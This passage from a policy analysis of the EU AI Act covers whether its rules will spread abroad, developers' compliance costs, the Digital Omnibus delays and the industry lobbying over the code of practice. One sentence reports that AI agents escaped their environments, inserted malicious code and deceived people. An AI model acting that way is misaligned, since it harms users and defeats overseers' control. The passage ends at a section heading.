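The request filter leads to the opposite result. The reviewers cost €20 million for European users and €80 million for the rest of the world, which has four times as many requests to check. The filter also blocks some harmless requests, which annoys security professionals. Switching the filter off outside Europe takes little more than checking where a customer is. On these figures, the developer would save €140 million a year by using it only in Europe.

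The first result assumes that the developer has no cheaper way to make the second version. If the developer could put the missing biology back by briefly training a copy of the finished model, at a cost of €20 million, the second version would cost €100 million instead of €480 million. One standard would still be cheaper, but a loss of 1.25% of sales outside Europe would be enough to change the decision. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung considered it an open empirical question how far such late adjustments could replace changes to the original training.

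Other factors can also favour a single version. Developers replace their models every few months, so they would have to pay for duplication each time. If California or another large market requires a similar measure, a version without it can be sold in fewer places. Applying lower standards outside Europe could also cause a scandal. European campaigners have criticised Nestlé for lower standards in its factories in developing countries, and AI companies get at least as much attention from journalists and their own staff.

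Legal liability could lead a developer to make its European and American products more alike or more different. If European tests reveal a fault in Tarn, an American court might find that the developer had good reason to suspect the same fault in the version it sells at home. The developer could respond by fixing both versions. But Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company might instead make its products more different, so that what it learns about one is weaker evidence about the other.

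### Where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rules to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. They expected the clearest de facto effect for products such as medical devices, where manufacturers usually sell one design worldwide and would have to repeat expensive studies if they changed it. They thought a de facto effect was unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses of AI, which are regional markets, and for the outright bans, since a company can keep a banned product out of Europe and still sell it elsewhere. Of the requirements, they thought risk management, documentation, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread, because companies pay for most of this work once.

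They thought a de facto effect was likely in some cases for foundation models, their term for what the Act calls general-purpose models, depending on whether the final law would cover these models and whether compliance would require changes to the original training. The law now covers them, but it is still uncertain whether compliance will require such changes, because developers can choose safety measures that are easy to switch off by region.

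They also described four ways in which governments might come to adopt similar rules, the de jure effect:

- **Blueprint:** a government copies the EU's text because it expects the rules to work. They considered this plausible for smaller countries that trade with Europe, for California, and for China's rules on private companies, but much less so for the US federal government.
- **International bodies:** the EU promotes its approach in negotiations and standards organisations. They found this plausible, since the EU has often influenced technical standards.
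- **Company lobbying:** companies that follow European rules everywhere ask their governments to bind local competitors too. They expected AI companies to try, but were unsure that it would work.
- **Conditions:** the EU makes trade or market access depend on similar laws. They thought this implausible for AI.

In Bradford's theory, lobbying is an important link between companies' behaviour and new laws. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU rule, a scheme for environmental management, for which anyone had demonstrated this lobbying. There is better evidence that countries copy EU rules. Bradford argues that the rules are convenient for countries with few specialists of their own because they are detailed and exist in many languages.

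More recently, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, supports this view with a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. In that analysis, nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country. This shows that the Act gets attention abroad, but many of these companies presumably sell in Europe and have to follow it there. Mentioning the Act also doesn't mean that they apply its rules to customers outside the EU.

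### Documents that other regulators can reuse

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes a version of the argument that depends less on what developers do to their models. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, thinks Europe's influence will come from the evaluations, documents and incident reports that the rules require. Developers have to produce these for the AI Office anyway. If regulators elsewhere can use them too, sharing them takes less work than preparing something new for each country.

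Evaluations support claims about what a model can safely do, documents let others check those claims, and incident reports show where the claims were wrong, so testers can improve their methods. Christoph proposes that every model report include a standard summary of its evaluations: which version the testers examined, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and which statistical tests and hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the testing was good enough without repeating it. Suppose a full set of documents costs €4 million and adapting an existing set costs €500,000. Five separate sets would cost €20 million, while one European set with four adaptations would cost €6 million.

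Such a system doesn't require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Canada could accept the European test results and still set a stricter limit. The system is therefore easier to achieve than a common law, but it is a weaker form of influence, because a government could also use the same results to support a looser limit.

Much of what Christoph considers necessary was missing in February 2026. General-purpose models had no agreed evaluation standards and few qualified evaluators, and nobody had a system for using incident reports from across the industry to improve the tests. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a common reporting format before its enforcement powers began in August. In October, GovAI found that developers still had no such format for biological risk. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a regulator in another country would need the developer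 or the AI Office to share the full model report.

Reuse also works best when the developer sells the same model everywhere. If Tarn has a request filter only in Europe, tests of the filtered version provide little evidence about the risks to Canadians. If Canada asks for evidence, the developer would also have to test the unfiltered version, which adds to the cost of having two versions.

Christoph expects the approach to be better suited to countries that import AI than to those that want to build it. Countries that want to build AI may prefer to pay for separate evaluations, because the work trains local experts.

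## The view that Europe's influence will stay limited

Sceptics of the Brussels effect accept that the AI Act binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they doubt that those companies will follow its rules elsewhere or that other governments will copy the Act. Some of their reasons are about cost and others about politics. A less common objection is that the law may well spread, but with little of Europe's protection of rights.

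### One model, with extra paperwork for Europe

The argument about cost uses Bradford's own condition that a product must be hard to divide for EU rules to spread. A developer can train one model, sell it everywhere, and write the documents the EU demands for the EU alone. Those demands don't change the model a Brazilian customer uses, and the Brazilian authorities receive none of the documents. European privacy law was different because a company that rebuilt its databases to comply had changed the product itself, whereas a model report only describes the product.

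Christoph hopes that regulators worldwide will use these documents, but he thinks a team preparing its first model report can choose to write it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. He warns that Europe's investment in regulation could end up as "an expensive island" if most teams write for Europe alone.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects the market for products that contain AI to be more fragmented than the one for internet platforms, with no single worldwide standard. Platforms are hard to split by region because they connect users in different countries. Most AI applications lack such networks, and a business can easily replace one model with another. Software firms and car makers already tailor AI to their customers, and governments that buy large systems can dictate their own specifications.

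This argument is more convincing for applications than for the models inside them. A car maker can sell one voice assistant in Germany and another in Texas, but it usually can't retrain the model both use. Most companies that build AI products start with a model from one of a few large developers, so that developer's training choices affect their products. If the developer filtered its training data to satisfy the AI Office, a small firm in Texas also gets a model trained on the filtered data.

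The argument is weakest for the most advanced models. Apart from following the copyright rules, providers of ordinary general-purpose models mostly have to produce paperwork. Providers of models with systemic risk must also work on the model itself, and some of that work, such as protecting the weights, is of little use if done in only one region. Developers also can't confine what they learn from a test to Europe, because a developer that finds its model helps people build biological weapons knows the same about the model it sells in America.

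For these models, the dispute is therefore mainly about safeguards around the finished model, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access. The sceptics have a good case here, because developers already give different customers different versions, and a company that can vet customers individually can also separate them by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several models that developers released only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos.

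### A forecast from 2022

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler tried to predict which parts of the draft AI Act would affect companies' behaviour outside Europe. He covered AI in regulated products, AI in services such as hiring, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. He expected a Brussels effect for some of these rules, but a much smaller one than European politicians hoped for.

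He was most confident about products such as medical devices, vehicles and industrial machinery. Foreign manufacturers already put these through European safety checks, and running a second production line with its own tests is expensive. Once they had adapted, they would want their own governments to keep domestic law consistent with Europe's. But he didn't think the EU would write the detailed rules alone. Large exporters would lobby, foreign governments would negotiate, and the European bodies that write technical standards work closely with international ones.

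For services, Engler distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's systems for placing job advertisements and suggesting candidates learn from a single network of users, so it would be hard to give Europe a separate model. A contractor that builds software to screen CVs already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it could follow the Act only for the European ones. Engler thought such a contractor might keep performance logs everywhere, because logging costs little once the system exists, but would be less likely to pay for human oversight and quality management where no law required them.

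He expected websites to tell visitors everywhere that a chatbot is a machine, since adding a notice is trivial. Phone apps might do so only in Europe, because many already have national versions. He expected the effects of the bans to stay mostly within the EU.

| Rules | Reach that Engler expected | His main reason | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Wide, with others helping to set standards | A second production line is expensive | August 2028 |
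| High-risk services on international platforms | Wide | The models learn from one network | December 2027 |
| Other high-risk services | Limited | Developers build separate models anyway | December 2027 |
| Chatbot notices on websites | Wide | The change is trivial | August 2026 |
| Chatbot notices in phone apps | Uncertain | Many apps have national versions | August 2026 |

It is too early to judge most of this forecast. The *Digital Omnibus*, which delayed the high-risk duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Engler was right that technical standards would matter a great deal, but they also held up the law. The delay may also weaken the effect he predicted, because a manufacturer has less reason to redesign a production line for a deadline that has already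 moved once.

The disclosure rules offer an earlier test, though they now require much more than a notice. Companies whose systems generate content must also mark it so that software can detect it as artificial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. One way to mark text is with a watermark. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the developer can make certain words slightly more likely, which leaves a statistical pattern.

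In August 2026 Anthropic published details of such a watermark. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology blog, wrote that the method looked broader than the law required and that many people were upset about it. He added that Google appeared to be doing something similar already.

If developers watermark more than they have to, that supports Engler's prediction about disclosure but not his reason for it, because a watermark that annoys customers is hardly trivial. Developers add the watermark while the model generates text, so they could in principle switch it off outside Europe. They might leave it on because the Act can also cover a foreign company's system if people use its output in the EU, and a developer can't know where a paragraph written in Chicago will end up. But the duty is only weeks old, so what companies have done so far is little guide to what they will do once they know how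 strictly Europe enforces it.

Engler made no forecast for general-purpose models, which the draft he analysed did not treat as a separate category, but his reasoning can be applied to them. Such a model resembles LinkedIn in training, because the developer makes one model for everyone. In use it is closer to the CV software, because conversations are separate and the developer can change the settings for each customer. His reasoning therefore implies, like the cost comparison for Tarn, that work on the training data would spread outside Europe but human review of suspicious requests would not.

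### A law that could spread without its protections

A country could copy the AI Act without achieving what Europe wanted from it. Crum attributes this argument to Almada and Radu (2024). In his summary, they argue that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the methods of product safety law, which are too limited for that, so countries that copied it would import the same weakness. This risk is called the "Brussels side effect".

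The EU chose product safety law partly because it can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It has a general power to harmonise rules for the single market, but no equivalent power to protect fundamental rights. The Act therefore treats an AI system as a product that must meet certain requirements before it goes on sale.

Product safety law usually measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works well for a brake that might fail, but it can understate harms spread across many people. Suppose hiring software takes a few points off every applicant from one poor district. Each applicant loses a little and can't easily prove it, so the risk in any single case looks small. But if most local employers use the same software, people from that district may struggle to find work at all. Other losses, such as having no way to contest a decision,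 are hard to express as a number.

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are abstract, so companies and private standards bodies have to turn them into technical specifications. The standards bodies are good at deciding how to test a machine, but they have much less claim to decide what counts as fair treatment, and the public rarely takes part in their debates.

These weaknesses could spread through companies, whose customers may assume that a product meeting European standards also respects their rights. They could also spread through legislatures. Most countries don't share the EU's constitutional limits and could base a law directly on rights, but a government with few AI specialists may find it easier to borrow a finished text.

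Treaties are another route to influence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting a convention on AI while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The convention's December 2023 draft began with principles, such as equality and human dignity, that would apply to all the AI it covered. A draft of the EU's negotiating instructions called for a text fully compatible with the Act. This put pressure on the convention to resemble the Act, when it might have filled gaps in it.

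The side effect can only be large if many countries copy the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that few have so far. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* suggests that in a field that changes as fast as AI, a law has to be good before other countries will take it as a model, which is a reason to expect this to continue. If so, the Act's flaws would make other countries less likely to copy it. The side-effect argument instead assumes that governments will copy a text without being able to judge it. Both probably happen, but copying without being able to judge the text seems more likely in small countries than in large ones with their own AI industries.

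Governments that do copy the Act don't have to give up anything better. A country with no rules on AI would gain some protection from an imperfect law, and could still pass a stronger law against discrimination. Copying the Act would do harm if it displaced a more ambitious proposal or led legislators to think the problem was solved. Almada and Radu wrote before the Act was in force, so this part of their argument was a prediction.

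The argument is stronger for the code of practice. Discrimination isn't among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and a developer can argue that it needn't assess discrimination because much weaker models can also discriminate. This matters less within the EU, where privacy law, equality law and the rules for high-risk uses partly cover discrimination. But a government that copied only the safety and security chapter would get detailed rules on catastrophes and very little on unfair treatment.

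### When governments start to care

European technology rules may have spread in the past partly because few people outside the industry cared about them. Cookie notices and requests to erase data mostly concerned lawyers and compliance departments, and heads of government seldom had a reason to intervene. But governments see frontier AI as a source of military and economic power, so they have much more reason to resist rules written in Brussels.

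American officials have resisted Europe's digital rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in those rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, blamed one EU law for 90% of the problems in transatlantic cooperation on AI. Crum notes that the success of the AI company DeepSeek increased China's confidence in its own technology and seems to have reduced its interest in working with foreign regulators. China and all the EU countries supported the joint statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

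*AI regulation*, an academic article that models the contest between jurisdictions as a game, similarly predicts that neither the EU nor the United States will be able to impose its rules on everyone else, because other countries have too much at stake to allow it. It predicts fragmentation with occasional cooperation. Some countries might even accept lower-quality models of their own if that improved their position relative to rivals.

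Some of this evidence is less direct than it looks. Helberg was complaining about the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large platforms, not the AI Act. Political hostility also affects governments more than companies' costs, since a second training run would cost a developer the same whoever is president. The US government could change developers' calculations only indirectly, by leading them to expect protection from European fines. They would then have less reason to comply even in Europe, and if they didn't comply, they would have no European practice to extend elsewhere.

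Political attention can also create demand for rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition. She pointed to cases that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", but Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have backed an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November Brussels was looking to a global deal after the American midterm elections.

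The US government has itself restricted who can use advanced models. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which had been widely available. It suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. The US government thus opposes foreign control of these models more consistently than it opposes control in general. It is therefore unlikely to adopt a European text, but it could still adopt some of the same requirements for its own reasons.

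### Europe as one rule-maker among several

Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong way to picture what the EU is doing, and proposes experimentalist governance instead. This theory, by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes independent governments that face the same problem and don't know which policies will work. No central body sets the rules. Each government tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and copies what seems to suit its circumstances. Over time, their rules may become more alike, or stay different where conditions differ.

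He thinks this fits AI partly because people know so little about its risks. Earlier digital rules dealt with problems such as privacy and defamation, which governments had regulated for decades. AI also raises questions about jobs, autonomous weapons and loss of human control, with which governments have less experience. Companies also see some benefit in regulation, because customers are more likely to trust a product if a public authority vouches for its safety. Every government therefore has some reason to regulate and something to learn from the others.

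Crum also finds the AI Act itself too open-ended to serve as a template. The Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaving standards for later and letting companies justify many of their own choices. It splits supervision between national authorities and the Commission, and either approach could prove more important. Penalties come only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem. The AI Office gave a similar description in 2026, saying it would continue to rely mainly on technical dialogue with companies and use its formal powers where that failed.

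The Act's outright bans are among the few parts Crum considers definite enough for other countries to copy. Engler expected companies to follow the bans only in Europe. They can both be right, because a ban is easy for a legislature to copy and also easy for a company to confine to one market.

The code of practice, which came out seven weeks before Crum's article, weakens part of his case. He says the Act does not address existential threats, but the code lists loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess. It also gives other governments a fairly detailed text to borrow. In other ways the code supports his case, since companies and independent experts helped write it, it draws on practices that developers had already adopted, and the EU can revise it.

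For Crum, success would mean that governments shared broad goals such as safety and innovation, compared results, and changed their own rules when something worked better elsewhere. Other countries would not have to adopt European rules. Suppose California found that a different kind of incident report gave earlier warning of cyberattacks, and the EU rewrote its template to match. Crum could count that as a success, but it would not show that the EU was an anchor, because California would have influenced the EU. If Canada studied the European rules and decided on something different, that would be a normal result under Crum's theory, though the EU would have failed as an anchor.

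The two ideas are compatible in one respect, because an anchor has to be binding but doesn't have to be original. The EU could take most of its ideas from Californian companies and British researchers and still be the place that enforces them with fines. Crum's theory explains how good rules might spread, but it gives less reason to expect a developer to keep a burdensome promise once a competitor has abandoned one. Learning also depends on governments seeing one another's results, and the most detailed evidence, in the model reports, goes to the AI Office in confidence.

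## The view that the rules go too far, and what the EU has conceded

Many European companies think the AI Act is too demanding, and the official who led its drafting now has doubts too. Most of the complaints concern high-risk uses, such as hiring software and medical devices. Complaints about the rules for general-purpose models come mainly from large developers and the US government. Critics often attack the Act as a whole, so it isn't always clear which rules they mean. The distinction matters because in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses but kept the dates for general-purpose models.

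### The companies that asked for a pause

On 3 July 2025 a group of European chief executives asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. The letter had 46 signatories a week later, when Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied to it in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter, now lists 58, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral.

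The letter describes EU rules as "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". Its signatories feared the rules would hold back European AI developers and keep other industries from using AI as widely as their foreign competitors. They wanted a pause to give companies time to comply and lawmakers time to simplify the rules. The pause would cover both the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, which were to begin 30 days after the letter.

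On the models, they argued that the code meant to explain the duties had not come out yet. Founders and investors had made the same point two days earlier, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Some governments were sympathetic. CEPA reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, and that a Czech deputy minister also wanted more time for companies. Spain's digital minister preferred to "synchronise" the deadlines rather than stop them.

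Most of the signatories use AI rather than train large models. They include a supermarket chain, an airline and a sugar producer, which will probably never write a model report. Mistral does train such models, and it signed the code anyway.

The model rules could still hurt companies that only use AI if developers released new models later in Europe, or not at all. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google accepted the code but warned that the Act and the code risk slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. It said AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034, but that figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't show how much any particular rule would cost.

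Lobbying for a pause continued after the rules for general-purpose models took effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for the EU to suspend the whole framework, including those rules, until at least August 2028. It also called for a legal mandate for the AI Office to consider innovation when enforcing the Act.

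### Draghi's argument about competitiveness

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, gave the critics their best-known argument. His 2024 report on European competitiveness called for deep reform of the EU's digital laws. EU leaders responded that November by calling for a "simplification revolution", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments to existing laws, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

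In September 2025 Draghi asked the EU to suspend the high-risk phase of the AI Act "until we better understand its drawbacks". He did not ask it to suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun six weeks earlier, but he did suggest that regulators should judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. That principle would change those duties, as the code requires developers to assess severe risks before release. Draghi's approach makes sense for harms that are small and easy to reverse, but it is much harder to defend for biological weapons, where the first demonstration of the risk could be an attack.

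Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post on European economic policy, gives an example of a product that the high-risk rules might keep out of Europe. An American entrepreneur was building software that adapts lessons to each pupil's weaknesses, but would not bring it to Europe. The Act classes software that evaluates pupils as high-risk and imposes duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight. It also bans schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions, so the software could not respond to their frustration. All of these rules would apply to such a product even if it used a general-purpose model that complied fully with the rules for those models.

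The post also criticises the chapter on models. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, told a Swiss newspaper that lawmakers had added the chapter under "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT had come out a week before the member states agreed on their version of the law. Mazzini now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all, and would have preferred to close specific gaps in existing law. The haste helps explain why the Act's duties for models are so short and vague. But the drafters of the code spent ten months turning those duties into detailed commitments, so the haste is a better argument against the Act's text than against the rules developers now follow.

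### What the cost figures measure

Most of the very large numbers critics cite are about something other than the AI Act. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from ERT, a lobby group of large European companies, mentions estimates that complying with regulation of all kinds costs around €500 billion a year. Draghi's claim that European companies pay 20% more for data than American ones is about the GDPR.

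The German AI Association (2026) cites a Commission projection that simplification would save up to €5 billion by 2029, and takes this as a sign of how large the problem is. However, the Commission was proposing the changes itself, and its figure estimates what companies would save, not what they have spent.

Silicon Continent points out that the United States produced 40 large models in 2024, while China produced 15 and the EU three. This gap predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some European developers, but differences in capital, computing power and talent could also explain the gap, and the count alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

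*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) relies on interviews. Its researchers checked whether different people coded the answers the same way, and asked interviewees to confirm the findings. Companies were broadly positive about the Act and thought a single European framework would create a level playing field and increase public trust. This is useful evidence against the idea that business as a whole opposes the law, but such interviews can't show what an average company pays to comply.

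The best official evidence of excessive cost comes from the law that amended the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It acknowledges a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Both problems concern high-risk uses. None of these figures shows separately what a developer spends on the duties for general-purpose models.

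### The American objections

In April 2025, while the code was still being drafted, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting it as it stood, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

Once companies began to sign, the complaint shifted to coercion. On 30 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said leading American companies were being forced to sign to get access to the European market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). The administration repeated the accusation two days later, when the Commission published the first list of signatories.

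Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined, so the accusation is not literally true. But companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and signatories were expected to face smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Without the code, American companies would have the same legal duties and less guidance on how to meet them.

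By September 2026 the US government had since set up its own voluntary framework, one that is hard to refuse, for reviewing some advanced models before release, potentially with up to 30 days of access for officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that the review of its Astra model was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." At a G20 summit on innovation, American industry leaders still criticised the EU's approach in front of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Elon Musk recommended an approach "relatively free of regulation".

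### The defenders' reply

The code's defenders answer that its strictest rules apply to very few companies. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes the code as a way to streamline compliance for a small number of leading developers. The code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind for the safety and security chapter. On this view, the rules can't be holding back thousands of European start-ups, because almost none of them train models large enough to be covered.

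This is a good reply to airlines and supermarkets, but a weaker one to a small developer trying to catch up. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose running the evaluations, hiring the staff and writing the reports costs €20 million a year. For Tarn's developer, with sales of €10 billion a year, that is 0.2% of revenue. For a European challenger with sales of €200 million, it is 10%. If the challenger's model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, the rules could protect the American leaders from European competition. The challenger can avoid most of these costs by staying below the threshold, but then it isn't competing at the frontier.

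Defenders also argued that a pause would be harmful. Margrethe Vestager, who steered the Act through negotiations as a commissioner, warned that reopening it so early would erode public trust. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought constant talk of rewriting the law created uncertainty for companies, according to CEPA. With a pause, a company that has already spent money on compliance also loses its advantage over rivals that waited.

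Academics and campaign groups defended the rules more directly. On 25 June 2025 a coalition including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton warned the EU against giving in to industry pressure on the code, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. Two weeks later, in EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts, academics and organisations opposed any delay or reopening of the Act. They wanted the Commission to focus on enforcing existing legal protections.

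### Why the code was late

The code was due on 2 May 2025. That month an EU official told Euronews (2025) that the plan was still to publish it before 2 August, when the duties would begin. The official had seen no sign that American companies were pulling back because of the change of administration in Washington. Caroli and Uuk attribute the delay partly to growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Both accounts can be true, because a company can take an active part in the drafting while pressing for weaker rules.

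The Commission presented the final text at workshops on 2 and 3 July. According to CAIDP, it included copyright provisions that participants had not seen during the drafting. The code came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Developers should have had three months to study it. The companies that asked for a pause had a fair point about timing, but the delay did them limited harm because the Act gave the Commission no power to fine model providers until August 2026.

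The pressure may have changed the code's content more than its date. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the EU would weaken some of the rules to satisfy American companies and the Trump administration. In June Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. Google later wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first one had. This suggests that developers won changes they wanted, but it doesn't show whether they won them through political pressure or good arguments in an open consultation. If the EU made concessions on general-purpose models, they are most likely in the wording of the code.

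The EU made no concession on the start date. The head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, insisted that the August deadline would stand. The Commission also declined, for the time being, to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported that Virkkunen did not rule out a pause if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, and promised a decision by the end of August.

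Observers had expected more delay. CEPA thought the duties for general-purpose models and the high-risk rules would most likely both be delayed by 12 to 24 months. On 29 July RANE (2025), a risk intelligence company, forecast that internal and American pressure would probably force the EU to delay or amend the Act. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule four days later.

### The Digital Omnibus

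The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The original proposal made the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready, with a final date of December 2027 for most uses. The German AI Association welcomed the package but objected to the variable start date, because companies couldn't plan for a date that the Commission might bring forward. Parliament and the member states replaced it with fixed dates. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

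The main changes, and the rules that stayed the same, are as follows:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed** | | |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| **Moved to another law** | | |
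| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Equivalent requirements in machinery law by August 2028 |
| **Added** | | |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
| AI Office powers over systems that developers build on their own models | Fewer detailed powers | Inspections, binding commitments and daily penalties |
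| **Left alone** | | |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2027 |

The last part of the table matches the official text, which makes 43 numbered amendments to the Act. None of them changes the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 or the fines in Article 101. The only amendment to the chapter on these models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The article on starting dates has new text for the bans and the high-risk rules, but the point that covers general-purpose models is unchanged.

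The companies that signed the July 2025 letter had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. The EU granted 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in products, but no delay for general-purpose models. It also made none of the concessions on these models that the 2026 lobbying paper requested, and the final law omits the paper's proposed innovation mandate for the AI Office. The paper's proposal to exempt systems with effective safeguards from the ban on sexual images was more successful. The final ban allows for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, unless the system is intended to make such images.

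The EU's concessions satisfied few critics. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes to the AI Act largely cosmetic and thinks the EU only bought time. Silicon Continent's example of teaching software supports Raposo's criticism. The developer would now have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, but would still have to meet them, and the ban on inferring pupils' emotions already applies.

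Trade unionists objected for the opposite reason. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI Act's safeguards into machinery law, and workers have weaker protection until it does.

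The omnibus, which the EU presented as simplification, also gave the AI Office more power over the large developers, including several that had lobbied against the code. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers apply to AI systems and add to those the Commission has over models.

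### Can companies still rely on the other deadlines?

A deadline affects companies only if they expect it to hold. Suppose a maker of medical software could prepare for the high-risk rules for €5 million, which would be wasted if the EU postponed them again, and would lose €6 million if it weren't ready when they began. It would prepare only if it thought the rules had more than an 83% chance of starting on time. For a company like this, a single delay may reduce confidence in the new date enough to make waiting the better choice.

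Tarn's developer has much more to lose. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost it €300 million. If it can comply for €50 million and is sure that the Commission would impose the full fine, it should prepare even if there is only a 17% chance that the date will hold. But if it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being fined, the expected loss falls to €100 million, and it will prepare only if the chance that the date holds is above 50%. Doubts about deadlines are therefore most likely to discourage companies from preparing when they also doubt enforcement.

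Further delay to the high-risk rules is quite possible. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's research service. The new dates are fixed in law, but the old ones were too, and companies have learned that lobbying for more time can work.

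The official reason for the delay doesn't apply to general-purpose models. Their developers already have the code, so they don't need to wait for technical standards, which the Commission had not requested for these models by October 2026. The Commission also enforces the rules itself, rather than leaving them to 27 sets of national authorities. The EU has twice kept to its dates for these models under pressure, first in August 2025, when the code was barely three weeks old, and again in 2026, when lawmakers were amending the Act and could have moved them, so there is little evidence so far that the next date will slip.

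The EU could still weaken the model rules without changing any dates, by giving the AI Office too much to do. Before the omnibus passed, Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warned that the Office was already short of staff and that its new responsibilities under the omnibus would add to the strain. The final law entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Without enough money, the Office will have to divide its staff between the models and the many products built on them.

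## Which developers signed, and why Meta refused

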